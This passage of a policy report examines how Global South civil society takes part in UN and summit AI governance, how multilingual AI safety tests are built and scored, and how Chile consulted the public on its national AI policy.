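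The United Nations timetable for the first morning gave governments two hours in the main hall and everyone else one hour. Divided equally, this would have given each of the 163 government delegations about 44 seconds and each of the more than 1,000 organisations present less than four seconds. In the thematic sessions, speakers had to sign up beforehand, which favours organisations with someone in Geneva who knows the procedure. Stakeholders could also apply to co-chair a session, but the United Nations wanted applications from senior representatives.

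The co-chairs then decided what to put in their summary. On 8 July, participants in a civil society meeting were still asking how the organisers chose contributors and used their input, according to Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026). Following up is even harder for a small group, because its travel grant has run out and new co-chairs take over the next year. The nurses would have to explain their request again to two new ambassadors.

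### Wide access in New Delhi

India offered civil society more ways to take part in its February 2026 summit than earlier hosts had. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes working groups, expert groups and officially accredited events before the summit. The main programme included civil society sessions, and the general public could attend. Few civil society groups had taken part at Bletchley, and Paris had restricted civil society's access to the main summit.

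However, the organisers did not admit civil society on the day the prime minister spoke, when heads of state and senior executives were present. Security may have been one reason. Missing prepared speeches does little harm, but being absent when governments negotiate the text matters more. Sequera Buzarquis, writing for the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC, reports in *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective* that organisers in both Paris and New Delhi kept civil society away from the negotiating tables.

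Hickok and colleagues found little connection between the civil society sessions and the decisions on the main agenda. They call this a "participation paradox", in which civil society gets more invitations to speak but little say over the agenda or decisions. Png makes a similar criticism. Hickok and colleagues' organisations ran a side event in New Delhi for more than 400 people, so they know the summit well but also have a stake in greater access. A stronger test would compare the working groups' results, which India published, with the declaration to see which proposals it included.

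The lack of a permanent secretariat for the summits is part of the problem. Each host sets its own procedure, and participants learned only in New Delhi that Switzerland would host the 2027 meeting. A foreign ministry can adapt to this more easily than a charity that has to apply for a travel grant a year ahead. A group that gets a sentence into a declaration also has no official way to check whether governments have acted on it.

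### Access and exchange in Geneva

Some civil society speakers spoke alongside government representatives at the UN Dialogue. APC, an international network of civil society organisations, gave a keynote address at a high-level session on 7 July (APC, 2026). Mosquera, who runs Diversa, an organisation in Ecuador, spoke on a panel in a session with heads of state and ministers. In *Participation Doesn’t End When the Room Closes* (2026), she writes that the richest exchanges often took place at side events, where people could sit at small tables and question each other.

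Five civil society coalitions reached a similar conclusion in the read-out that the Global Network Initiative published on 31 July. They praised the co-chairs for bringing in diverse participants, but wrote that there were few chances for governments and others to engage directly. They also said that women, Indigenous peoples and other groups were underrepresented, and that attention to human rights varied widely between sessions.

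Egriselda López, one of the co-chairs, accepted part of this criticism at the 8 July meeting, acknowledging that Indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene* transcript mentions interpretation in six languages, which wouldn't help someone who speaks only Quechua or Hausa.

The coalitions also asked the UN to help people from the Global South get visas, to confirm speakers once they are on the list, and to make changes to panels at least two weeks ahead. These requests suggest that visas and late changes caused problems in July. But the coalitions did not report how many people missed the meeting or which panels changed, so the size of the problem is unclear.

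Some organisations described the consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". Global Partners Digital (2026) had warned in April against a format of one-way speeches. That format would be difficult to avoid in a meeting of 3,000 people, since even a short reply to each speech would take up most of the time. Smaller working groups could allow discussion, but the organisers would have to choose who joined them.

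Both co-chairs attended the meeting in Geneva on 8 July, before they had published their summary, so civil society organisations could still try to influence what they wrote. Organisations seem to have had no such opportunity in New Delhi.

### What happened to the demand for red lines

Campaigners wanted governments to agree on "red lines", meaning prohibitions on certain uses of AI. This demand can be followed almost all the way through the UN process.

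| Stage in 2026 | Who | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Written submission, 30 April | Global South Alliance | Success would include "agreed definitions of 'AI red lines'" and a shared understanding of how to apply moratoria |
| Opening speech, 6 July | António Guterres | "AI must never strip away dignity or entrench discrimination" |
| Read-out, 31 July | Five civil society coalitions | The summary must call for "clear prohibitions or moratoria", with a list of examples |
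| Areas of convergence in the summary | Co-chairs | Human rights "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle" |

The Global South Alliance did not list the uses it wanted to prohibit in April. It wanted red lines to cover those that posed unacceptable risks to human rights, democracy and social well-being. By the end of July, the alliance and four other coalitions had a list of examples:

- biometric mass surveillance
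- social scoring that leads to worse treatment
- manipulative or deceptive design
- AI that enables lethal force
- AI that selects targets without meaningful human control
- AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats

Other groups had made similar requests. In May the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) advised the UN Dialogue to issue recommendations on prohibited uses, and on 3 July Global Partners Digital asked the co-chairs to include red lines in the official outcomes.

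Guterres used the phrase "red lines" himself, but mainly to state principles. Elsewhere in the speech, he called more specifically for a ban on autonomous weapons that kill without human control and for zero tolerance of AI-generated sexual images of children.

The four areas of convergence, as the UN Innovation Network presents them, include human rights and the protection of children but no red lines. A ministry could satisfy the wording by considering the rights of the people it watches, without ending the surveillance. The demand became more specific between April and July, but what governments appeared to agree on remained general.

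Several of the coalitions' examples were unlikely to win agreement. Two of the six concern lethal force or targeting, and the General Assembly had limited the UN Dialogue to non-military AI. Governments may themselves want to use surveillance and social scoring. The example about chemical, biological and nuclear threats probably had the best chance, since 27 countries had already recognised a similar danger in Seoul.

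Campaigners also hadn't settled how strict red lines should be. The Latin American and Caribbean position published by Globethics (2026) calls for red lines "with no exception for purpose or actor". The coalitions' read-out instead applies human rights law to identify uses that governments can't justify as lawful, necessary or proportionate. A government might argue under the second approach that cameras used to catch murderers were proportionate, but the first would allow no such exception to a ban.

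A narrower demand might get further in 2027. One discussion group on 8 July proposed a minimum set of prohibitions that countries could sign within a year, and gave child sexual exploitation material as an example. Hardly any government would defend such material in public. But starting with the easiest ban could delay action on surveillance for years, and surveillance matters a great deal to many Southern campaigners.

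### How coalitions pool their effort

Few organisations have the resources to follow every stage of this process alone. In 2025 the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies as well as rights groups, and the Centre for Communication Governance launched a project called Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI). It collects views from many organisations, combines them into shared documents and gives members access to meetings they might not have attended on their own.

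MAP-AI's events had more than 500 participants, in person and online, and about 120 speakers, according to Sequera Buzarquis. Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI Calls for Inclusive, Rights-Based AI Governance Ahead of UN Global Dialogue* describes consultations on four continents that fed into one written submission. TEDIC could therefore contribute its knowledge of Paraguay without having to analyse every UN document itself.

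MAP-AI also works between meetings. In September, *Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI) Solicits Applications* (Tewari, 2026) invited people to join working groups that would develop concrete policy proposals. On 2 October, MAP-AI published an open letter urging governments not to treat the urgency of AI risks as a reason to leave people out. The letter had 80 endorsers, including organisations and individual experts.

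Joint texts, like the G77's statements, can hide disagreements. The October letter favours several overlapping initiatives over a comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator. Sequera Buzarquis, whose organisation belongs to MAP-AI, complains that the current system has no binding multilateral treaty and no independent body to check compliance. Several narrow treaties might satisfy both sides, but an official who read only the letter would underestimate how much some members want binding rules.

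Pooling can also make support look broader than it is. TEDIC belongs to both the Global South Alliance and MAP-AI, two of the coalitions that helped write the July read-out. When five coalitions sign a text, some organisations may therefore be counted more than once. A published list of members, without duplicates, would make the level of support much clearer.

### Professional advocates and the grassroots

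A common objection to civil society participation is that those who attend these meetings are professional advocates, often with Northern funding, rather than the people AI affects. A lawyer who speaks in Geneva on behalf of data workers may never have done their work, and the workers may not know she is speaking for them.

Attendance at the 8 July meetings gives this objection some support. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) divides the 180 participants into 70 from civil society, 39 from foundations and standards bodies, 24 academics, 19 government representatives, 17 people from industry and 11 from think tanks. It has no separate category for workers or affected communities, so a union nurse and a Brussels-based policy officer would both count as civil society.

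Funders can also influence who attends and what they discuss. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to Germany's Green party, chose its fellows from among "emerging or experienced leaders and experts" and expected them to discuss subjects important to the global green movement, including ecology, labour and human rights. Many Southern campaigners already care about these subjects, but a group that mainly wanted cheaper computing power would have had less reason to apply.

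The best argument for having organisations speak for affected people is that those people need specialists. The UN consultations lasted six months, and a nurse can't spend that long learning which subjects a General Assembly resolution excludes. She may reasonably want someone to do it for her, as she would hire a lawyer for a court case. But unlike a lawyer's client, a community usually can't dismiss an organisation that chose to speak about it.

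Foreign money can also protect independence. Sequera Buzarquis describes legal pressure, smear campaigns and reprisals against people who document harm from AI. A local government or company is unlikely to pay for research into its own abuses. She therefore wants public or multilateral funds to support independent participation. Participants in a session on 8 July preferred a mix of sources and local funding. Local funding would reduce the influence of foreign foundations, but it could give governments more influence over the groups they fund.

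Many advocates admit they can't replace the grassroots. The Global South Alliance named affected communities, supply-chain workers and Indigenous peoples among those missing from global discussions, and wanted them to help set priorities from the start. On 8 July, other participants argued that engagement should begin with how communities themselves define the problem. A village might worry more about water for its fields than about whether a data centre's AI is biased, and an AI specialist could easily miss that.

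A disclosure rule would help officials judge each contribution. Organisations could state who paid for the work, which communities they consulted and how those communities could correct the text.

### Proposals for the May 2027 Dialogue

Several proposals for improving the second UN Dialogue mainly need better organisation. The five coalitions want earlier notice of panel changes, clearer roles for the co-chairs, and a way to contribute for people who can't attend or don't get a chance to speak. They also want the new co-chairs to consult people at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting that falls between the two Dialogues. Mosquera asks the UN to publish agendas and documents well in advance, which would give small organisations time to consult their members.

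The Global South Alliance wants other changes that cost money: help with visas and travel, materials in more languages, and online access that works on a slow connection. Visa problems may differ in 2027, when the meeting moves to New York and foreign participants will need permission to enter the United States instead of Switzerland.

The alliance also proposes a civil society liaison to support the co-chairs, a chance to comment on draft outcomes, and reports explaining how the organisers considered each contribution. These reports would have been especially useful to the campaign for red lines. The co-chairs could have explained whether they omitted a proposed ban because governments opposed it, it concerned military AI or nobody had discussed it. Campaigners would then have known whether to change the proposal, take it to another forum or lobby particular governments. With more than 1,500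 contributions, the co-chairs would probably have to answer similar proposals together.

Aneja and Gupta want a more decentralised system, with regular regional meetings that have the money and authority to shape the Dialogue's priorities. This would reduce travel and make it easier to use regional languages. It would also require governments to give up some control over the agenda, which they may resist more than a request for earlier paperwork.

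They also argue that researchers and affected communities have already documented many harms, so another discussion of the same evidence would achieve little. The UN Dialogue could instead produce practical tools, such as standards for public purchasing and systems for reporting incidents. If it published a model contract clause requiring tests in local languages, the nurses' union could take the clause to its health ministry without travelling to New York.

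## Safety institutes and testing in local languages

A contract clause requiring tests in local languages is useful only if someone can run them. Testing requires speakers of the language, access to the model, computing power and enough independence to publish a bad result. African and Asian speakers have supplied much of the local knowledge for such tests, but institutions in richer countries usually control the rest.

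### From a patient's words to a safety test

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation described a message that a pregnant woman in Malawi might send to a health chatbot when her waters break. She needs to go to a health facility, but the local phrase for waters breaking translates literally into English as "thrown away water", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). A model that takes the phrase literally may reply as if she had only poured out some water.

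Sibande's example shows how a translated English test can miss the way a patient would describe an emergency, though Sibande gave it as an illustration and didn't report that any model had failed this way. The English test would contain "My waters have broken," and a word-for-word translation would produce a phrase about breaking that no mother in Malawi uses. The model might recognise the English idiom behind it, give the right advice and pass. But a real patient would write that she had thrown away water, a phrase the test never included.

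Even a good translation of an English test leaves out situations that the original didn't cover. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis, which is much more common in India than in most Western countries. A health test translated from English may not include the questions Indian patients have about the disease.

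Suppose a midwives' association wants to test the chatbot in Malawi properly. It could work in six steps:

1. Collect real situations. Midwives list the emergencies they see and the words women use for them. The chatbot's operator can add old messages, with the patients' consent and without their names.
2. Write prompts with speakers. Women from several districts write each message as they would send it, including slang and spelling mistakes. They also write harmless messages, such as one from a pregnant woman who really has emptied a bucket. Otherwise a model that sent everybody to hospital would get full marks.
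3. Define a harmful answer. A clinician might decide that a reply to the emergency message fails unless it tells the woman to go to a health facility at once.
4. Ask local reviewers to score the answers. At least two speakers score each answer separately, without knowing which model wrote it.
5. Measure how far the reviewers agree.
6. Report to the developer or regulator. The report gives the date, the version of the model and the worst failures. The testers keep some prompts secret, so that the developer can't train the model to pass them, and repeat the test after each update.

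A simple percentage can exaggerate agreement when most answers are safe. Suppose two reviewers score 100 answers. Both call 80 of them safe and 10 harmful. They disagree about the other 10, and each reviewer calls five of those harmful. They agree on 90% of the answers, but each has called 85 safe and 15 harmful, so they would have agreed on about 74.5% even if they had given out those verdicts at random (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

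(0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The midwives' result was 0.61, so they should look at the 10 disputed answers before publishing. The definition of harm may be vague, or a phrase may mean different things in two districts.

### A health test made with Indian communities

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes Samiksha, a health test that followed a similar process in India between June and August 2025. Three organisations ran it: the Collective Intelligence Project, Microsoft Research India and Karya, which offers paid data work to people with few opportunities.

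The researchers first interviewed five health organisations, four of which had already used chatbots, and grouped the responses into themes such as maternal health and care of older people. Fifteen native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam then wrote 810 questions. One was whether papaya leaves help against dengue. Another was what to do when older women at home recommend breastfeeding straight after birth but hospital doctors prevent it. A translated medical exam would be unlikely to include that kind of disagreement between family and doctors.

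Twenty-three native speakers rated answers from three models for clarity, helpfulness, completeness and accuracy, and recorded voice notes to explain their scores. They also compared the answers in pairs. Overall, they preferred Qwen3, a Chinese model, and liked Meta's Llama 3.1 least.

The researchers also had two AI models score the answers, which is much cheaper than paying people. These AI judges gave almost everything high marks. Their scores correlated at only about 0.13 with the human reviewers' scores (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship) and at about 0.40 with each other. A developer that relied on them would have thought much better of its model than the speakers did.

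Samiksha is better at measuring usefulness than medical safety. Reviewers judged accuracy by whether an answer seemed trustworthy, and had no reference answers from doctors to check against. Hamna and colleagues chose not to use reference answers because writing them takes a lot of expert time and many of the questions have no single right answer. That choice is reasonable for a question about feeding a large family, but on a medical question, a reviewer without medical training could approve a fluent answer that was dangerously wrong.

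The people who wrote the questions were also aged 19 to 36 and used chatbots regularly, and all but one had studied beyond high school. The health organisations partly made up for this because they worked with poorer and rural communities, but a villager who had never used a chatbot might have asked different questions.

### Results in African and Asian languages

Government institutes have jointly tested models in several languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report on an early 2025 exercise that covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a much smaller experiment with one model.

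| Evaluation | Languages | Prompts | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vij and colleagues | Ten, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu | More than 6,000 newly translated | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's |
| Hamna and colleagues | Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam | 810 written by speakers | Sarvam-M, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 405B | Speakers preferred Qwen3 overall |
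| *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* | English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog | 75 per language | Llama 3.1 8B | No unsafe answers in English, 9.3% in the other languages |

In the government exercise, results in other languages were generally a little worse than in English, by up to about 10 to 15 percentage points. The two models did worst at resisting attempts to get round their safeguards. In Kiswahili, Japanese and Korean, at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time in this category. On privacy, however, English did worse than the other languages. The models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili, so a Kenyan ministry could avoid a good deal of risk by choosing the better one.

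Kenyan reviewers found answers that mixed Swahili with English, and others that gave part of an illegal procedure before warning that it was illegal. The AI judge also made mistakes, such as counting an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as "no refusal".

Translation also caused problems. One Telugu prompt, taken from a Japanese dataset, asked about the family of a man in Yokohama. The model replied in a mix of Telugu and English and made irrelevant claims about Iceland and an American actress. The reply showed that the model was bad at Telugu, but not whether it would reveal private information about somebody in Hyderabad.

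The AI judge's verdicts differed from those of human reviewers on 15% of Telugu answers and 18.9% of Japanese ones. Even a modest overall rate can hide serious errors. In one set of 800 Japanese answers, the AI judge passed 59 of the 111 that people found unacceptable. The four human reviewers on the Korean team also sometimes disagreed sharply with each other, and some changed their own verdicts when they looked again.

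The smaller experiment found no unsafe answers out of 75 in English and between five and eight in each of the five other languages. The true rate in English could still be as high as about 4%, so the real gap may be smaller than it looks, but some gap is likely because all five languages did worse. However, software translated the prompts and scored the answers, and the other two evaluations show how unreliable such scoring can be. The experiment took about two hours on a consumer computer, so a university in Lagos or Manila could easily repeat it with native speakers as reviewers.

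All the models tested are from 2024 or 2025, so these scores don't describe the best models of late 2026, but the test methods will remain useful for longer. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) offers six open tests that cover up to 16 Indian languages. They examine whether models refuse dangerous requests, as well as bias related to caste, which a bias test written for the United States would probably omit.

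### Which Southern countries have safety institutes

Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said at the New Delhi summit that Kenya was the only Southern member of the international network of safety institutes. That is true only if Singapore, another member, doesn't count as Southern. None of the network's ten members is in Latin America or South Asia.

Membership hadn't widened by November 2026, when *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined all ten institutes and described Kenya as the only African member. In late 2025, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

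A country can have an institute without belonging to the network. India announced one in January 2025, to be spread across universities and other partners. China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association. Even specialists can be unsure which countries have institutes. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads a responsible AI centre in Madras, said in New Delhi that the South had no safety institutes able to join the discussion except Kenya's, "and of course India, I presume".

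A country can also belong to the network without having much of an institute. In August 2025, Segun and colleagues found no dedicated AI safety institute in Africa, although Kenya was already a member of the network. Adan and colleagues do count Kenya's body as an institute, with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but they found no public record of computing power reserved for its tests.

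### Contributing to a test without running it

Kenya's role in the network's joint tests has grown. In the multilingual exercise, its staff scored and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In a later test of AI agents, in July 2025, they also wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Besides Kenya and the lead institutes, only one institute contributed new tasks.

Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three published exercises. The institutes that led each exercise ran the models and built the scoring tools. Kenya could add a local scam to the test, but the published record doesn't show that it could repeat the test on its own after a model changed.

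There is no record of Canada running a model either, so poverty is not the whole explanation. Either country may have preferred to concentrate on languages. But the arrangement had a drawback in the agent test, where automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, was not a member. In the earlier multilingual exercise, the AI judge had agreed with Kenyan reviewers on at least 95% of the Kiswahili answers, so reliable scoring on one kind of task does not guarantee reliable scoring on another.

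Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and asked who controlled the design, the computing power and the access to models. They rated the African participants' independence as high in only two projects, one by Sunbird AI in Uganda and one by a team at two Johannesburg universities. Sunbird worked on speech recognition and the Johannesburg team on how well models detect the sentiment of a text, so neither project was mainly a safety test. In all three safety tests in the sample, someone other than the African participants controlled the computing power or the access to models.

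Masakhane, a research community that works on African languages, designed a test called Uhura and used it on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, partly with free credits from OpenAI. Free credits are a sensible way to start, but researchers who need more next year may hesitate to publish results that embarrass the company providing them. Uhura also consisted of tests translated from English, and AfroBench, another Masakhane project, covered 64 African languages but adapted many of its tasks from English. A low score may therefore reflect a badly adapted question as well as a weak model.

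Researchers in Barcelona used a single consumer-grade graphics processor to test AI on fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries. Some of the hospitals' clinicians became co-authors, but no African institution designed the study or analysed the results. Many hospitals could buy the same processor, but they would also need specialists with the time and authority to use it.

Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test. Kenya could, for example, run the fraud tests itself and publish the results. This would require little extra work from the network, since Kenyan staff have already written the tasks. Giving every institute access to the internals of commercial models would be harder, because developers worry about theft.

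### The African Agenda's figures and plan

Segun and colleagues report that 11 of the 41 African states measured (26.8%) showed some activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The figure comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose researchers collected their data between November 2021 and November 2023. It leaves out later work, such as the AI policy framework that South Africa published for comment in 2024. The index's second edition is planned for July 2026, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026).

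The 26.8% figure is also almost certainly well above the share of African states that could test a model, because a country counted if the researchers found at least one government framework, government action or initiative from outside government. Kenya was the only country with all three, and its framework was a digital masterplan that called for a future AI strategy.

Many more countries have laws they could build on. Of Africa's 54 countries, 36 have data protection laws and 39 have laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. A regulator that can already punish a clinic for leaking patient records could also act when a chatbot leaks them, if it has staff who can show that the leak happened.

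Segun and colleagues propose a plan with five parts:

1. Base AI policy on human rights, and involve affected communities in decisions.
2. Set up an African AI safety institute that tests locally developed models, evaluates frontier ones and advises governments.
3. Teach the public about AI through schools, free courses and awareness campaigns.
4. Build an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages.
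5. Hold a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years.

A shared institute makes sense because few African countries could afford their own. There has been some progress towards one. The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance are setting up an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, with several years of Canadian and British public money. The hub is a research centre rather than an official body for the continent, and its funding could end if either government's priorities change.

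Educating the public will take longer. In a survey of 3,095 South Africans, about two-thirds understood very little of what "AI" means. A patient can notice that a chatbot has given bad advice without knowing the term, but she may not realise that software wrote it or know where to complain.

The early-warning system is the riskiest part of the plan. It would monitor social media, messaging services and radio in real time for harmful content, and help the authorities stop it from spreading. But a government that doesn't tolerate opposition could use the same system to find its critics. Independent journalists or universities would be safer operators than an interior ministry, and the system should cover only public posts.

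### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Five organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. The founders are Digital Futures Lab and Ravindran's centre in India, the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, argued that many Southern countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. Meanwhile, civil society groups can find problems that laboratories miss, because they work close to where people use AI.

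In its first year, the network planned to build tests in several languages, classify harms related to gender, write guidelines for public purchasing, develop evaluation methods that cover effects on jobs, and examine whether AI health tools help doctors. The purchasing guidelines may have the most immediate effect, because a government can use them in its next contract.

Thigo suggested at the launch that the network publish a safety report for the Global South, using a broad definition of safety. In May, Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026) announced one, with a first edition planned before the 2027 summit in Switzerland. The report will look at how people build and use AI across the South, classify the harms and identify where existing safety frameworks fall short. It would have to come out months before the summit to influence the agenda, while the hosts are still choosing themes.

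The network will need clear rules on links with companies. Kalika Bali, who co-chairs the planned report with Vukosi Marivate, worked on Samiksha at Microsoft Research India. Her experience is an advantage, but readers will want to know who handled any findings about Microsoft.

Another problem is that several networks are competing for the same money. Ravindran pointed out that Africa, China and the UN all had similar projects, and wondered how many of them the Gates Foundation would want to fund. He suggested choosing problems that people can solve only by working across borders. One example might be a test in Kiswahili, which people speak in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda.

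### What companies promised in New Delhi

On 19 February 2026, AI companies made two voluntary promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists the signatories as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

The companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). They also agreed to evaluate their models in more languages and cultural settings. Bhatia and colleagues call the language commitment a massive step forward but warn that it could become a box-checking exercise.

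The usage data may be less helpful for safety than it sounds. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes the Indian ministry as saying the data is meant to inform policy on jobs, skills, productivity and economic change. A count of health questions in Malawi wouldn't show how many people received dangerous answers, but it could show officials where to look for them. Thigo, for instance, said Kenyans were using one model for emotional support and companionship, which suggests testing how it responds to someone in distress.

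It is still unclear whether the companies have kept their promises. The day after they signed, Abhishek Singh of India's AI mission was still asking how to enable compliance and how companies would share the data. The answers matter because companies could reasonably describe very different work as a multilingual evaluation. One could test a model in Hindi once, with translated prompts and an AI judge, while another could pay speakers of 20 languages to write new prompts and do the scoring.

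Regular publication would make the promises much easier to check. Bhatia and colleagues want companies to release detailed results and report improvements to the communities that helped them. They also want independent researchers to be free to test models without legal threats, since companies that choose their own evaluators can avoid the difficult ones. For each language, a useful disclosure would include the model version, the number of prompts, who wrote and scored them, and the failure rate before and after any changes.

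### Languages, pay and the duty to act

Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, said in New Delhi that Africa had more than 2,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages and that the hub was building datasets for 50. Even one language can require several tests. People in Nairobi and Mombasa, for example, speak Kiswahili very differently.

Paying speakers need not be the main obstacle. Samiksha paid 10 rupees for each question written and 20 for each evaluation. If each answer were rated once and each comparison made once, payments for 270 questions and three models would total about 35,000 rupees, or roughly $400, per language. Repeating this for all 7,000 languages would cost less than $3 million. By comparison, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft said in New Delhi that the company planned to invest $50 billion in infrastructure across the Global South by the end of the decade.

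This estimate leaves out most of the difficult work, which includes finding and training the speakers, checking their questions, managing the project and paying clinicians. Some languages have no common written form, so the test would have to use speech. Crampton also pointed out that companies need to repeat evaluations because a model's behaviour can change after its release. But nobody has to test every product in all 7,000 languages. A health ministry can start with the languages its patients speak and the emergencies most likely to kill them.

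The pay in this estimate is also low. A person who wrote 50 questions for Samiksha and adapted another 50 from English would have earned about 1,000 rupees. The five health organisations were unpaid. Hamna and colleagues found them willing to help but able to spare only a few hours. The Johannesburg team relied on volunteers too. A larger programme can't rely on unpaid work indefinitely, especially from organisations that look after patients. Developers could pay into a common fund that an independent body distributes, so that no organisation depends on the company whose model it criticises. Communities may also want a licence that limits how companies reuse their questions.

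Developers don't have to act on the results of a test, even a well-funded one. Amir Banifatemi, the responsible AI chief at the technology company Cognizant, said in New Delhi, "There is no penalty of not being safe." Most outside testers also see a model only after its release. None of the twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues studied had documented access to a commercial model before its release, so their findings came too late to influence the release decision.

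A government that buys AI can write a penalty into its contract. Malawi's health ministry could require the chatbot's supplier to pass the midwives' test before the first payment and again after every major update. If a large foreign company refused, the ministry could give the same test to a local supplier with an adapted open model, one of the routes in the UN Panel's November brief.

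## Public consultation on national AI strategies and laws

A national AI strategy or law can cover every ministry and company in a country. Governments that write one usually ask the public to comment on a draft. This is consultation on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, meaning that people can give their views but officials decide.

Hernández, Canales and de Souza (2022), in *Inteligencia Artificial y participación en América Latina*, compared how Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay wrote their AI strategies. They found that the governments had made an effort to collect comments through basic channels such as websites and email, but had given citizens too little power over decisions that could affect their rights.

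### Where comments gain or lose influence

Whoever writes the first draft of a policy has a large advantage, because most comments will be about what the draft already contains. Hernández and colleagues therefore want governments to involve people at the design stage.

People also have to hear about the draft. A notice in a government gazette reaches lawyers and lobbyists, who read it for work, but few villagers. A radio announcement reaches more people, but that doesn't help much if they can't read the language of the draft. Hernández and colleagues recommend offline ways to announce a consultation, distribute the documents and collect comments, because many people have poor internet access or none.

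Sixty days is plenty of time for a company with a legal department to respond to a consultation, but a nurses' union has to summarise the draft, translate the summary, hold branch meetings and agree on a reply, mostly in the evenings after work.

Officials then sort the comments, and their method can determine which ones have the most influence. A consultation might receive 400 copies of a campaign letter against the software, 80 personal stories from patients, and 20 legal submissions that propose new wording for particular clauses. If officials sort by clause, the legal submissions will fill most of their spreadsheet, but if they count comments, the campaign letter will carry the most weight. Both methods could overlook the patients' stories, which may contain the best evidence of harm.

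Finally, the government can explain what it accepted and rejected. Hernández and colleagues found that people had trouble tracing what had happened to their comments, or why. They also list disappointment with earlier consultations as a known reason organisations stop taking part, so a government that doesn't explain its decisions may get fewer comments next time.

### Chile's regional meetings and online consultation

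Chile asked the public for their views before drafting its AI policy. President Sebastián Piñera ordered the policy in August 2019, and the government planned to launch it in April 2020. Unrest and the pandemic delayed the launch, which left time for broader participation, according to *AI National Policy* (2025), an entry in the OECD's policy database.

Chile's government held 69 regional meetings in 2020, and interest groups organised another 70 and submitted their ideas. More than 8,000 people took part in the meetings and online seminars, according to a decree in the Diario Oficial de la República de Chile (2021). The science ministry's report, *Consulta Pública de Inteligencia Artificial* (MinCiencia, 2021), gives a figure of more than 7,000.

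Both figures probably include many people who only listened. Gobierno de Chile's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023) mentions more than 5,300 people at 15 events, about 350 per event, and few people can speak at an event of that size. If these events were the seminars in the total, at most about a third of the participants attended the smaller meetings, where they could contribute more.

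Officials turned this material into a draft and put it online from 15 December 2020 to 27 January 2021, which included Christmas and part of the summer holidays. Only 209 people and organisations replied. About 71% of respondents identified as men and 21% as women. About 87% had at least a university degree, and 21% had a doctorate. Half lived in the Santiago region, and three other regions had no respondents.

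The draft had put technological infrastructure ahead of training people, and respondents questioned why buying equipment should come first. After the consultation, the ministry moved training to the top. It also added an objective on teaching workers to use and understand AI, with retraining for those whose tasks software might take over. In the section on inclusive AI, it added protections against discrimination for women, sexual minorities, Indigenous peoples and people with disabilities.

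However, the ministry kept control of the structure. More respondents strongly agreed with "safe AI" (65.2%) than with any of the draft's other five principles. The ministry then merged it into "inclusive AI", but said it would cover the same content there.

MinCiencia published the detailed replies online, so outsiders can check its account. Its report also aimed to explain why the ministry had accepted some contributions. Many governments do less, but people whose proposals were rejected would learn more from the reasons for the rejection.

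Chile updated its national AI policy in 2024. Over 600 people answered a two-month online consultation, and more than 300 gave their views through a UNESCO method that included working groups in six regions, according to Semanario Local. The online response roughly tripled, but far fewer people met face to face than in 2020, when the ministry held meetings in every region. The government made the update official by decree in January 2025 (Diario Oficial de la República de Chile, *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, 2025).

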